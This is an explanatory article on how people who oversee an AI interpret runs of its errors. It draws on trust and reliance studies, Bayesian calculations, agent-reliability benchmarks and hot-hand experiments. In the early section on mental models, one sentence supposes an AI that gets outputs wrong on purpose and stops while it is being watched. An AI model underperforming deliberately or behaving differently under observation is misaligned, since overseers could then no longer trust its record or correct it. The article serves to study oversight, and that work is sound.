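# How People's Mental Models of an AI Shape Their Reading of Its Errors

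## What an overseer sees, and three ways of seeing the AI

An overseer is a person who checks the outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and can accept, correct or stop them. Examples include radiologists who review a program's readings of scans and programmers who approve code that an AI writes. Few overseers can see how the system arrives at an output, so they have to judge what the next one will be like from the successes and failures they have seen.

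Suppose a clerk at an insurance company reviews letters that an AI drafts for customers. The first seventeen letters were correct, and the next three each contained an error. What should the clerk expect of the twenty-first?

An error run is several errors in a row, or nearly so, and a success run is the same for successes. How much an error run should worry the clerk depends partly on the base rate, the long-run share of outputs that are errors, which the clerk can only estimate from twenty letters. It also depends on whether the errors are independent, meaning that an error is equally likely whether or not the previous output was one. A continuation expectation is the belief that a run will go on. For success runs, this is called the hot hand belief, after basketball players who seem unable to miss. A reversal expectation is the belief that a run is due to end, which is the gambler's fallacy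 when the outcomes are independent. For example, a fair roulette wheel is no more likely to stop on red after five blacks in a row.

### Chance, breakdown or character

How the clerk interprets the AI's errors depends a lot on their mental model, a working belief about what kind of thing the AI is and why it succeeds or fails.

A clerk who sees the AI as a random process puts the three errors down to chance, since random errors sometimes occur close together. The clerk assumes that the AI hasn't changed and that the twenty-first letter is as likely to be wrong as any other, and so goes on checking as before.

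A clerk who thinks of the AI as a tool will suspect that it has broken or that somebody has used it for something it wasn't designed to do. Perhaps the software changed overnight, or the last three letters were about flood damage and the first seventeen about cars. Either way, the errors have a cause that is probably still there, and the clerk should stop and look for it.

Someone who sees the AI as a skilled agent takes the errors as signs of poor ability, low effort, or an intention to get the letters wrong. This reading is the hardest to turn into a prediction, because a weak writer will keep making mistakes, a good but careless one may improve after a reminder, and one who fails on purpose may stop while the clerk is watching.

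Few people work such a model out in full. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses the term "folk theories" for the informal, often partial and unspoken explanations that help people make sense of a technology and decide how to act toward it. A researcher who knows the technical account of a system can still reason about it with a folk theory. People also explain the same behaviour differently. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), some participants took a chatbot's flattering or authoritative replies as attempts to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text.

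The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a similar division between three stances toward a complex system. The physical stance explains behaviour by its causes, the design stance by its purpose, and the intentional stance by beliefs and goals. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, based three short videos on these stances. The videos presented large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as machines, tools or companions. The 470 participants, US adults without special knowledge of AI, watched one video or none and then rated how much such models have each of 40 mental capacities. On a seven-point scale, viewers of the companion video gave an average of 2.76 and everyone else 2.40. The effect appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604. Five minutes of video can therefore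 shift a mental model slightly. The experiment is more relevant to seeing AI as a tool or an agent than as a random process, because the machine video explained a mechanism, and a mechanism can be perfectly regular.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is how reliable a person believes the AI to be, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is how often the person acts on the AI's output. Over-trust is more trust or reliance than the AI's error rate warrants.

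In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn against treating reliance as a sign of trust, because a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a clerk with two hundred letters to send by five o'clock may think poorly of an AI's drafts and send them anyway.

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same from graduate students. The students trusted human teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They thought AI was unreliable but used it a lot. One called it "terrible at math" and also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The study had only eight students, so it shows that people can trust one source and use another, but not how common this is.

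Chen and colleagues offer larger samples but less direct evidence. In their first sample, people who watched the tool video trusted language models' outputs more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31 out of 7). People in the second sample answered factual questions while seeing an AI's answers, and the videos made no detectable difference to their overall reliance on the AI. Every group agreed with it between 74% and 77% of the time. A difference appeared only when the AI's answer contradicted itself. In those cases, viewers of the machine video followed it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Since the trust ratings and the reliance figures come from different people, the comparison is suggestive at best.

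Trust still has some bearing on how much people rely on an AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants across the conversation styles switched from approval to rejection after talking to an AI. Of the kinds of trust analyzed, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only modestly (a coefficient of 0.21). If the clerk rates the AI lower after three bad letters, that is weak evidence that the clerk will read the next one more closely.

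A person can rely on an AI the right amount overall but still rely on the wrong outputs. Raees and Papangelis therefore favour a stricter standard, appropriate reliance, which requires the person to accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones case by case. A clerk who accepts every letter from an AI with a 5% error rate will be right 95% of the time without telling good letters from bad ones. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review tested novices, so it is less clear how well people who oversee an AI for a living would meet this standard.

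### Where the question comes from

Research on judgments of streaks goes back to 1971, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people expect even a small sample to resemble the population it came from. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky introduced the hot hand fallacy in 1985. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reviews later research, which found that whether people expect a streak to continue or end depends largely on whether they attribute it to skill or chance.

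Research on trust in automation developed through studies of people who supervise machines. It treats trust as an attitude that people form under uncertainty, and is mainly concerned with trust that doesn't match what the machine can do. This mismatch can lead to misuse, which is relying on the machine too much, or disuse, which is relying on it too little.

Research on how people accept algorithmic advice is more recent. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it forecast better than humans did, and called this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in 2019. Herold and colleagues combined this research with the work on streaks by showing people the same records attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or dice.

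### Why a language model fits none of the three models

A large language model produces text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The same question may therefore get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters, and at zero the software always takes the most probable piece. Answers still vary in practice, mainly because servers process users' requests in batches whose size changes with traffic, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the AI company Thinking Machines. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the answer.

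The resulting variation is large. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent (a language model that operates a computer by itself) solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. In a similar test in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on the model Sonnet tried each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once and only 12 every time.

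Sonnet's randomness varied greatly from task to task, unlike that of a die, which has the same odds on every throw. On most tasks, its score hardly changed from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.007 on the median task. On the tasks where results did vary, the standard deviation was 0.350.

An error rate alone doesn't show this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successes, and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The insurance clerk can't compute this because the clerk sees only one draft of each letter.

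The tool model is appealing because companies engineer these systems, sell them and release new versions. But people can usually learn a tool's limits, such as the five-kilogram maximum on a kitchen scale. Rabanser and colleagues test, among other weaknesses, for failures when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a database returns its columns in a different order. If changes this small can cause errors, the system's limits are very hard to find. They also note that the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. People whose idea of a machine comes from such equipment will read variation as a fault, although it is normal in a language model.

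Conversation also invites people to see the AI as an agent. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) argues that chat interfaces strengthen this impression by showing one answer at a time, which hides the variation and can make the model look like a knowledgeable expert. In the study, 19 people at a university saw both a single answer and sets of ten answers to the same question. Ratings of trust and human-likeness did not differ significantly, but the sample was too small to settle much. In interviews, some participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign of reliability. But one participant who saw differing answers thought the model was "really knowledgeable" because it had so many facts to offer. The same person said that disagreement on a rare topic would lower their trust.

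### What people believe about how an AI decides

Many people now think of AI as a chatbot. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, report that about three in ten of 5,119 US adults named chatbots when asked what technology first came to mind for AI, while only 8% named robots or science fiction.

*How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses a poll of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Asked what an AI does when it answers a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background writes the reply. Only 28% chose the accurate description, that it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next. The four figures add up to 100%, so people with no view presumably picked an answer too.

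Lookup and script are both tool beliefs, and together they make up two thirds of the answers. A wrong entry in a database yields the same wrong answer every time and doesn't affect the other entries. Someone who pictures the AI as a database therefore has no reason to try the same question again and little reason to doubt the next answer. Using chatbots does not seem to correct this picture. Among regular users, 27% chose the accurate description and 44% chose the database.

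When asked how an AI decides, people describe something more like an agent, though an odd one. In the first study of *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 participants rated either a typical AI or a typical person on a scale from 1 (decides by feeling) to 9 (decides by reason). The AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. Chen and colleagues' participants similarly rated language models at 4.60 out of 7 on cognitive capacities and 1.75 on emotional ones. Tiredness or a bad mood can excuse a colleague's mistakes, but an overseer who believes that an AI decides by reason alone would blame its mistakes on faulty reasoning or faulty information.

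The belief may also affect what people do. In a later study in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, 626 participants heard that another player would divide a dollar with them, and that neither would get anything if they refused the split. Everyone was offered ten cents. When told the other player was an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% when told it was a person. Participants again rated the AI as more driven by reason than the person, but its ratings for reason and feeling differed by only 1.27 points, compared with 5.78 when an earlier group judged AI in general. The questions were worded slightly differently, so the drop is only weak evidence that a general belief about AI weakens when people face a particular decision. Participants also gave their ratings after choosing, so they may have adjusted the belief to fit the choice. Some may have accepted because they saw less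 point in punishing an AI for unfairness, which has more to do with blame than with beliefs about how it decides.

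## What a run of errors shows, by probability theory

An insurance clerk believed that an AI got about 5% of its letters wrong, but it has just got three in a row wrong. The chance that the next letter is wrong too is 5%, 17% or 34%, depending on what the clerk assumes about how the errors arise.

### One run, three calculations

We can leave the seventeen correct letters aside for now. If the clerk knows that the error rate is exactly 5% and that errors are independent, the probability of three errors in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Even after such a run, the next letter still has a 5% chance of being wrong. A clerk who is certain of the rate can't learn anything about it from the record, however bad.

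Usually the 5% is only an estimate. Statisticians often express this uncertainty with a beta distribution, which spreads the clerk's belief over every possible error rate from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each error adds one to *a*, and each correct output adds one to *b*. Beta(1, 19) averages 1/20, or 5%, and carries about as much weight as a record of twenty letters with one error. One more error raises the estimate to 2/21 (9.5%), a second raises it to 3/22 (13.6%), and a third to 4/23 (17.4%). A clerk with longer experience of the AI should revise the estimate less. If the clerk starts from Beta(10, 190), which also averages 5% but has the weight of two hundred letters, three errors raise the estimate only to 13/203, or 6.4%.

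The AI may also have broken. Suppose it is either sound, with a 5% error rate, or faulty, with a 40% error rate, and that before the run the clerk thought a fault had a probability of 1%. The odds of faulty to sound are then 1 to 99. A faulty AI is eight times as likely to produce an error as a sound one (0.40/0.05), so by Bayes' rule each error multiplies the odds by eight:

- After one error the odds are 8 to 99, a probability of 7.5%.
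- After two errors they are 64 to 99, or 39%.
- After three errors they are 512 to 99, or 84%.

The next letter is therefore wrong with a probability of 0.84 × 0.40 + 0.16 × 0.05, which is about 34%.

| Errors in a row | Next error, known rate | Next error, uncertain rate | Next error, sound or faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 5% | 13.6% | 18.7% |
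| 3 | 5% | 17.4% | 34.3% |

A clerk who is unsure of the error rate should react most to the first error, while one who suspects a fault should react little to the first and much more to the next two.

The calculations correspond loosely to the three mental models. A random process has a fixed rate, like dice. With a skilled agent, the clerk is estimating an ability, and with a tool, the clerk is judging whether it still works. This matching is only an illustration, since the mathematics doesn't tie a beta distribution to agents, and experiments are needed to find out what people expect after a run.

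The 84% also depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the clerk had put the chance of a fault at 1 in 1,000, three errors would raise it to 34%, and the next letter would be wrong 17% of the time. Three errors are also much weaker evidence of a mild fault than of a serious one. With the original chance of a fault, if a faulty AI erred only 10% of the time, each error would double the odds of a fault, and the clerk would end at 7.5%.

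When the seventeen correct letters are included, the clerk's estimate under an uncertain rate becomes 4/40, or 10%. It would be the same if the three errors had been scattered among the twenty letters. The probability of a fault, however, depends on when the fault could have started. If the AI has been either sound or faulty since the first letter, each correct letter multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Seventeen correct letters outweigh the three errors, and the probability of a fault is only 0.2%. But if there was a 1% chance that something broke just after the seventeenth letter, the earlier letters don't affect that probability, and the figure is 84% again. It matters that the errors came last only if the AI's error rate can actually change, for example after an update.

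One correct letter after the run lowers the probability of a fault only from 84% to 77%. Fourteen correct letters in a row bring it back to 1%.

### Runs that arise by chance

The figure of 1 in 8,000 is the probability that three particular letters are all wrong. An overseer who notices a run somewhere in a long record needs a different figure, because the run could have started in many places.

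Let *p* be the error rate and *a*ₙ the probability that *n* independent outputs contain no run of three errors. A record without such a run must begin with a correct output, with one error and then a correct output, or with two errors and then a correct output. For *n* of three or more, this gives

*a*ₙ = (1 − *p*)*a*ₙ₋₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)*a*ₙ₋₂ + *p*²(1 − *p*)*a*ₙ₋₃,

starting from *a*₀ = *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1. For 200 outputs, the probability of at least one run of three errors is about 2% at a 5% error rate, 16% at 10%, and 73% at 20%. It rises so steeply because doubling the error rate makes any three given outputs eight times as likely to be all wrong.

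A clerk who reviews 200 letters a day from an AI with a 5% error rate will see three errors in a row about one day in 43. If a company employs a hundred such clerks, two or three of them will see a run like this on a typical day, even though the AI's error rate hasn't changed. In a record of only twenty letters, the probability of such a run is 0.2% at a 5% error rate and 11% at 20%. A run in a record that short is therefore hard to attribute to chance if the AI's error rate is really 5%, but not if the true rate is much higher.

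### What a run of successes shows

After *n* checked outputs without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The bound is the error rate *p* at which a run of *n* outputs without an error would have a 5% probability, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For the clerk's first seventeen letters, 3/*n* gives a bound of 18%, and the exact bound is 16%. Seventeen correct letters are therefore compatible with an AI that gets one letter in seven wrong. The clerk would need about 60 letters without an error to bring the bound down to 5%, and about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

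When errors are rare, an error is much more informative than a success. With a Beta(1, 19) prior, seventeen correct letters lower the estimated error rate from 5% to 2.7%, while a single error raises it from 5% to 9.5%. After that error, it takes nineteen correct letters to return to 5%. An overseer who reacts more strongly to one error than to one success can therefore be fair.

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the clerk caught every error, since a missed error counts as a success. It also assumes that the letters checked resemble those still to come, so three hundred correct letters about cars put no bound on the error rate for letters about floods. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

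### Errors that cluster by task

In Milletarì and Kundu's model, a task arrives and the AI then succeeds with a probability specific to that task. In their example, three quarters of the tasks have a 20% chance of success and the rest have an 80% chance, so the AI succeeds 35% of the time overall.

If these tasks arrive in random order, the record looks exactly like that of an AI that fails every task with a probability of 65%, and an error doesn't help predict the next output. But if the AI retries a task it has failed, the second attempt fails 75% of the time, because a failed task is more likely to be one of the hard ones. The same AI can therefore show independent errors when tasks arrive in random order and clustered errors when tasks are repeated.

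Errors cluster by task much more strongly in some current AI systems than in others. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each agent tried every task 20 times, and software checked whether the right records had changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 58.3% of the time. It failed 147 tasks on all 20 attempts and completed 231 on all 20, so its result never varied on three quarters of the tasks. If its chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, it would have been very unlikely to complete even one task on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, had nearly the same average, 57.4%, but it failed only 31 tasks every time and completed only 68 every time.

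About 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failures were on tasks it never completed, compared with 14% of Kimi-K3's. If GPT-6 Astra fails a task, an overseer should expect it to fail again, but retrying with Kimi-K3 is often worthwhile.

Other measurements show that results tend to repeat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long skilled people take on software tasks, then runs AI agents on the same tasks several times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of these sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and a task's difficulty depended only on how long it takes a person. The excess may mean only that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, so it doesn't show that one failed run causes another. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports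 mixed outcomes for 22.5% of model-task pairs on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, so more than three quarters were unanimous.

Errors can also cluster by type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, gave 13 agents three attempts at each task. In the "B-divert" class, 11 of them did not get any task right on all three attempts. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of retail tasks but only 8% of car insurance tasks. If an overseer's queue switched from retail to car insurance, the AI would seem to have broken down, even though it had not changed.

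On very easy questions, the best models' remaining errors look more scattered. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, grouped into families of four similar questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but got four out of four within a family only 85.8% of the time on average. If errors were independent, models with 96% to 98% accuracy would get four out of four 85% to 92% of the time, so scattered errors could account for most of the drop. Errors still clustered by question type across the whole test, with 73% of wrong answers involving visual perception.

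*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, the part that is the same on every try, and variance, the part that changes. On two sets of difficult exam questions, the share due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer. On the hardest questions, it also tended to be greater in larger models, except in one model family. A wrong answer after long reasoning is thus more likely than other errors to change on a second try. These results come from single questions, though, and it is unclear how far they extend to tasks of many steps like those in Li and colleagues' study.

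### Errors within one long task

An overseer may also watch an AI work through a single long task, such as repairing a program. Even independent errors are a serious problem in such a task, because they accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, has only about an even chance of completing 69 steps.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate would then halve with every fixed increase in task length, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long, so success fell faster on short tasks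 than a constant rate predicts.

Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. The rate appeared to decline for every model. An overseer might conclude from this that an agent becomes safer to leave alone once it has worked for an hour without failing.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% chance of failure per hour and half carry 10%. The average failure rate is 30% in the first hour. It falls to 24% in the second hour because the tasks that survive are mostly the easier ones, although the risk has not fallen on any task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In METR's data, these runs gave no evidence that the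 risk declines, and for the five strongest models in the older of two releases, the risk appeared to rise. This result depends on several assumptions Zhao could not check. In the newer release, the same pattern appeared for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for an AI faster than human working time suggests.

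These studies record only whether an agent completed a task, so they can't show whether one error makes the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by giving language models a list of words, each with a number attached. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as errors.

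Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the history of the conversation so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue text in likely ways, and a series of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another. Even some models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, became less accurate when the history contained errors.

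Here an error run does make another error more likely, but this self-conditioning has limits. On a very simple task, Qwen3 thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a later study of errors in long runs, cites this finding but does not test it independently. For models that answer without thinking, removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning, while asking them to check their own answers did not eliminate it.

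The clerk should therefore find out whether the AI drafts each letter in a new conversation. If it does, the model doesn't see the errors in one letter when it writes the next, so self-conditioning can't explain the run. If a non-thinking model drafts all the letters in one long conversation, three errors are a reason to start a new conversation.

### When a run is informative

A run is most informative when errors are normally rare and some plausible cause would make them common. Suppose the clerk's AI had an error rate of 20% when sound and still 40% when faulty. Each error would then only double the odds of a fault, and three in a row would raise its probability from 1% to 7.5%. A single error from the AI with a 5% error rate when sound is as strong a sign of a fault as those three.

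It is hard to say how likely such a fault is in practice. Zhao checked whether failures clustered in time by comparing METR's runs of the same task, some started at about the same time and others at different times. There was no sign of clustering, though the test would have missed a modest effect. Benchmark runs are also poor evidence about breakdowns, because researchers try to keep the system fixed, and Zhao's main analysis excluded runs that ended in fatal errors. The 1% in the clerk's calculation would have to come from the company's own record of updates and outages.

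The clerk may learn more from what the wrong letters have in common than from the length of the run. Suppose nine in ten letters concern cars and have a 1% error rate, while the rest concern floods and have a 41% error rate. Overall, 5% of letters are wrong. If the subjects arrive in random order, a clerk who ignores them should put the chance of an error in the next letter at 5%. A clerk who knows these rates and checks the subject should put it at 41% for a letter about floods and only 1% for a letter about cars, so stopping the AI altogether would be an overreaction.

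The clerk should also check whether the three wrong letters came from three separate errors. If the AI misread a policy number once and copied it into all three, the letters are evidence of only one error. The odds of a fault then rise eightfold once instead of three times, and the probability of a fault is 7.5% rather than 84%.

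## How beliefs about the source change what people expect after a run

People tend to expect black after seeing a roulette wheel stop on red five times, but they tend to expect another basket after seeing a basketball player score five times. When Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky introduced the hot hand fallacy, they surveyed 100 basketball fans, and 91 thought a player was more likely to score after making the last two or three shots than after missing them. On average, the fans put the chance of a hit at 61% after hits and 42% after misses.

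A record of reds and blacks can have the same pattern as a record of hits and misses, so the pattern can't explain why people expect a run of reds to end but a run of baskets to continue. Gilovich and colleagues traced both expectations to the belief that even a small sample should look like the process behind it. After five reds, a black would make the sample look more like the output of a fair wheel. After five baskets, the sample no longer looks like chance, so fans conclude that the player is hot. But gamblers could equally conclude that the wheel is hot, and this theory doesn't explain why they usually don't.

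### Skill, randomness and intention

The psychologists Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer argued in 2004 that people learn the two expectations from different kinds of experience. Human performance often comes in streaks, because people tire, recover, and gain or lose confidence. Many other sequences tend to reverse. For example, taking three red sweets from a bag leaves fewer red ones for the next draw.

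Ayton and Fischer had 32 students predict 200 spins of a computerised roulette wheel that was half red and half blue. Before each spin, the students chose a colour and rated their confidence. The longer a colour had repeated, the less often they chose it. But their confidence rose after a run of correct predictions and fell after a run of wrong ones, at least for runs of up to four. The colours and the students' results were equally random, since no method of choosing could beat 50%. The students therefore expected a run of one colour to end, but expected a run of their own correct or wrong predictions to continue.

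This is some of the little evidence on runs of failure, because later studies often look only at success. One weakness of the comparison is that the students could see that half the wheel was red but didn't know their own success rate. Ayton and Fischer had also told about half of them that they could learn a system to beat chance, and a student who might have found one would be right to become more confident after several correct predictions.

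In a second experiment, 33 students saw sequences of 21 symbols and judged whether each came from a skilled person, such as a basketball player, or a chance device, such as a coin. They tended to attribute streaky sequences to the person and rapidly alternating ones to the device. They also tended to attribute sequences that switched half the time to the person, although coin tosses switch that often on average. An overseer with the same idea of chance would look for a cause behind an AI's errors even when they were no more clustered than independent errors usually are.

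People don't always expect a streak to continue when its source is human. In another experiment from 2004, Burns and Corpus described a roulette wheel, a competitive car salesman and a little sister shooting baskets. They told participants that each outcome had occurred in 50 of the last 100 attempts. The less random people thought a source was, the more likely they were to expect its streak to continue. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, point out that participants expected the salesman's streak to continue but were about equally likely to expect the sister's to continue or end, although she was described as trying to improve. Someone's effort to succeed therefore has less effect on people's predictions if they think success is mostly luck.

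Caruso, Waytz and Epley (2010), in *The intentional mind and the hot hand*, found that people more strongly expect a streak to continue when the intentions of the person behind it are clear or prominent, according to Braga and Jacinto (2024) in *May the intentional candidate win*. People who readily attribute intentions to objects also had this stronger expectation, which suggests that people can expect a hot hand from a source that isn't human.

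Roney and Trick showed people a run of four heads or four tails and asked them to predict the next toss. People with no particular focus tended to expect the run to end. More people expected it to continue when the researchers drew attention to the person tossing the coin and the same person made the next toss, although the coin's chances were the same in both cases.

### When the overall success rate is low

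In these studies, people usually saw a streak and little else about the person's record. Braga and Jacinto examined what happens when people also know a long-run success rate. They asked 198 participants to imagine managing a sales department and showed them three monthly records from one salesperson. Each record contained ten negotiations, five successful and five not, and ended with three successes. Participants predicted the next negotiation and rated, from 1 to 7, how intentional the performance was.

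| Stated success rate | Predicted another success | Rated intention |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 5.66 |
| Unknown | 62% | 5.00 |
| 50% | 52% | 5.04 |
| 10% | 38% | 4.41 |

A low success rate weakened both the expectation of another success and the impression of intention, although the difference in intention between the 10% and unknown groups could be due to chance. Perceived intention explained only a small part of the effect on predictions, about 0.10 of the standardised effect of 0.62 between the 90% and 10% groups. Much of the rest may come directly from the success rate, since a salesperson who closes 90% of deals will probably close the next one, whatever their intentions.

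The records also made the lowest rate hard to believe. A salesperson who really closed 10% of deals would close five or more out of ten only about once in 600 months, and participants saw three such months. Those who still predicted success may have thought the salesperson had improved.

In a later study, Braga and Jacinto had 95 management students judge job candidates whose success rates were 20%, 80% or unknown. The students held the 80% candidates more responsible for a streak of successes than for a record that alternated between success and failure. They made no such distinction for the 20% candidates. An overseer who reasoned like this would attribute a run of good outputs from a usually poor AI to luck, and might miss a real improvement.

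It is less clear what this means for a run of errors from a usually good AI, because Braga and Jacinto tested only success streaks and note earlier findings that people are less likely to expect a bad run to continue than a good one.

### Rabin's urn

The sources in many of these experiments also differ in how well people know their base rates. Most people know how often a fair coin lands heads, but not how often a stranger closes a deal. In 2002, the economist Matthew Rabin proposed a model in which uncertainty about the base rate can lead people to expect some runs to end and others to continue, even if they think about all sources in the same way.

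Rabin's imaginary observer updates beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule but has a mistaken picture of chance. As Rao and Hastie explain, the observer pictures outcomes as balls drawn from a small urn and never put back. Suppose the insurance clerk pictures the AI's letters as an urn of ten, two of which are wrong. The chance that the first letter is wrong is 20%. If it is wrong, one wrong letter remains among nine, so the chance that the next is wrong falls to about 11%. After a second error, no wrong letters remain, and the clerk is certain that the third letter will be right. If the errors were independent, the chance would stay at 20%.

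This expectation of a reversal depends on the clerk knowing what the urn contains. Suppose instead that the clerk thinks there is a 3% chance that the AI is faulty, in which case eight of the ten letters are wrong. Each error then uses up a wrong letter, which makes another seem less likely, but it also raises the clerk's estimate of the chance that the AI is faulty.

| Errors in a row | Next error, as expected by a clerk who imagines an urn | Next error, if errors are independent at each rate |
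|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 18% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 40% |
| 3 | 71% | 60% |

After one error, the probability of the faulty urn rises from 3% to 11%. This rise is too small to offset the removal of a wrong letter from the sound urn, so the clerk expects an improvement. After two errors, the probability of the faulty urn is 46%. Six of its remaining eight letters are wrong, and the sound urn has no wrong letters left, so the probability that the next letter is wrong is 35%. A third error would make the clerk certain that the AI is faulty, and the probability that the next letter is wrong would then be 5/7, or 71%.

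The mistaken picture of chance therefore makes the clerk too calm after one error and too alarmed after three. It could also explain why people expect different things from wheels and athletes. They are sure of a wheel's rate, so they expect a streak to reverse, but they have to estimate an athlete's rate from the record, so they expect a long enough streak to continue.

### A bingo cage, an analyst and a stock

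Many earlier experiments can't separate this explanation from one based on agency. They often gave an exact rate for a coin or wheel but none for a person, or described a person whose rate might be changing. Even Burns and Corpus, who gave the same past record for every source, described both the salesman and the sister as trying to improve.

Rao and Hastie kept the information about rates the same in six online experiments with 1,351 US participants in total. Each participant judged sequences from one of three sources: a mechanical bingo cage that released red or blue balls, an investment analyst whose portfolio rose or fell each quarter, or a company's stock, whose price rose or fell. The cage was a random device, the analyst was a person with a goal, and the stock was neither.

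Each participant saw 18 sequences of eight outcomes, shown one at a time, and predicted the ninth outcome in each. Six sequences ended in a streak of two to seven identical outcomes, and twelve ended in a reversal. The experiments came in pairs. Participants gave the probability of the next outcome in one experiment and chose which outcome would come next in the other.

The first pair of experiments gave participants no information about the base rate. The second fixed it at 50% for every source, so the cage held 50 red and 50 blue balls and the analyst's portfolio rose in half of all quarters. In the third pair, participants knew that the rate was equally likely to be 25%, 50% or 75%. The table shows the average probability participants gave to a streak continuing after two identical outcomes and after seven.

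| Base rate | Bingo cage | Analyst | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 46%, then 75% | 49%, then 81% | 48%, then 84% |
| 25%, 50% or 75% | 45%, then 76% | 51%, then 86% | 52%, then 77% |
| Fixed at 50% | 43%, then 46% | 48%, then 64% | 45%, then 70% |

When the rate was uncertain, the longer a streak grew, the more people expected it to continue, even when the source was a bingo cage. They were roughly right to do so. With three possible rates, the correct probability of another rise after one fall and seven rises is 72%. Participants' estimates were slightly too high for the cage and the stock, and considerably too high for the analyst, where they averaged 86%, above the highest possible rate.

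With the rate fixed at 50%, the correct answer is 50% after any streak. Only the cage led participants, on average, to expect a reversal at every streak length, putting the chance that the streak would continue below 50%. This average changed little as the streaks grew, but participants differed in their responses. With the cage, 54% gave lower probabilities after longer streaks, compared with 20% when the cage's contents were unknown.

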